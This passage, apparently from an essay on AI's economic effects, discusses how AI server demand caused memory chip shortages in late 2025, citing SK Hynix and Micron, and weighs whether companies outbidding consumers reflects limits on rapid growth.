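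The physical limit is easiest to see in memory chips. AI servers need a lot of memory and new memory plants take years to build, so prices rose sharply in late 2025. In October the South Korean manufacturer SK Hynix said it had already sold all its production for 2026. In December the American manufacturer Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand so it could supply more to larger customers such as data centres. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought memory was a good indicator of the shortages that very rapid growth would cause.

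Sceptics can fairly say that clever software has not ended the shortage of memory chips. Their opponents can reply that AI companies have obtained the chips anyway, because they pay more than makers of phones and home computers can. Kulveit and colleagues warned that AI-run businesses might one day outbid people for land and energy, but people still run the businesses now outbidding consumers for memory.
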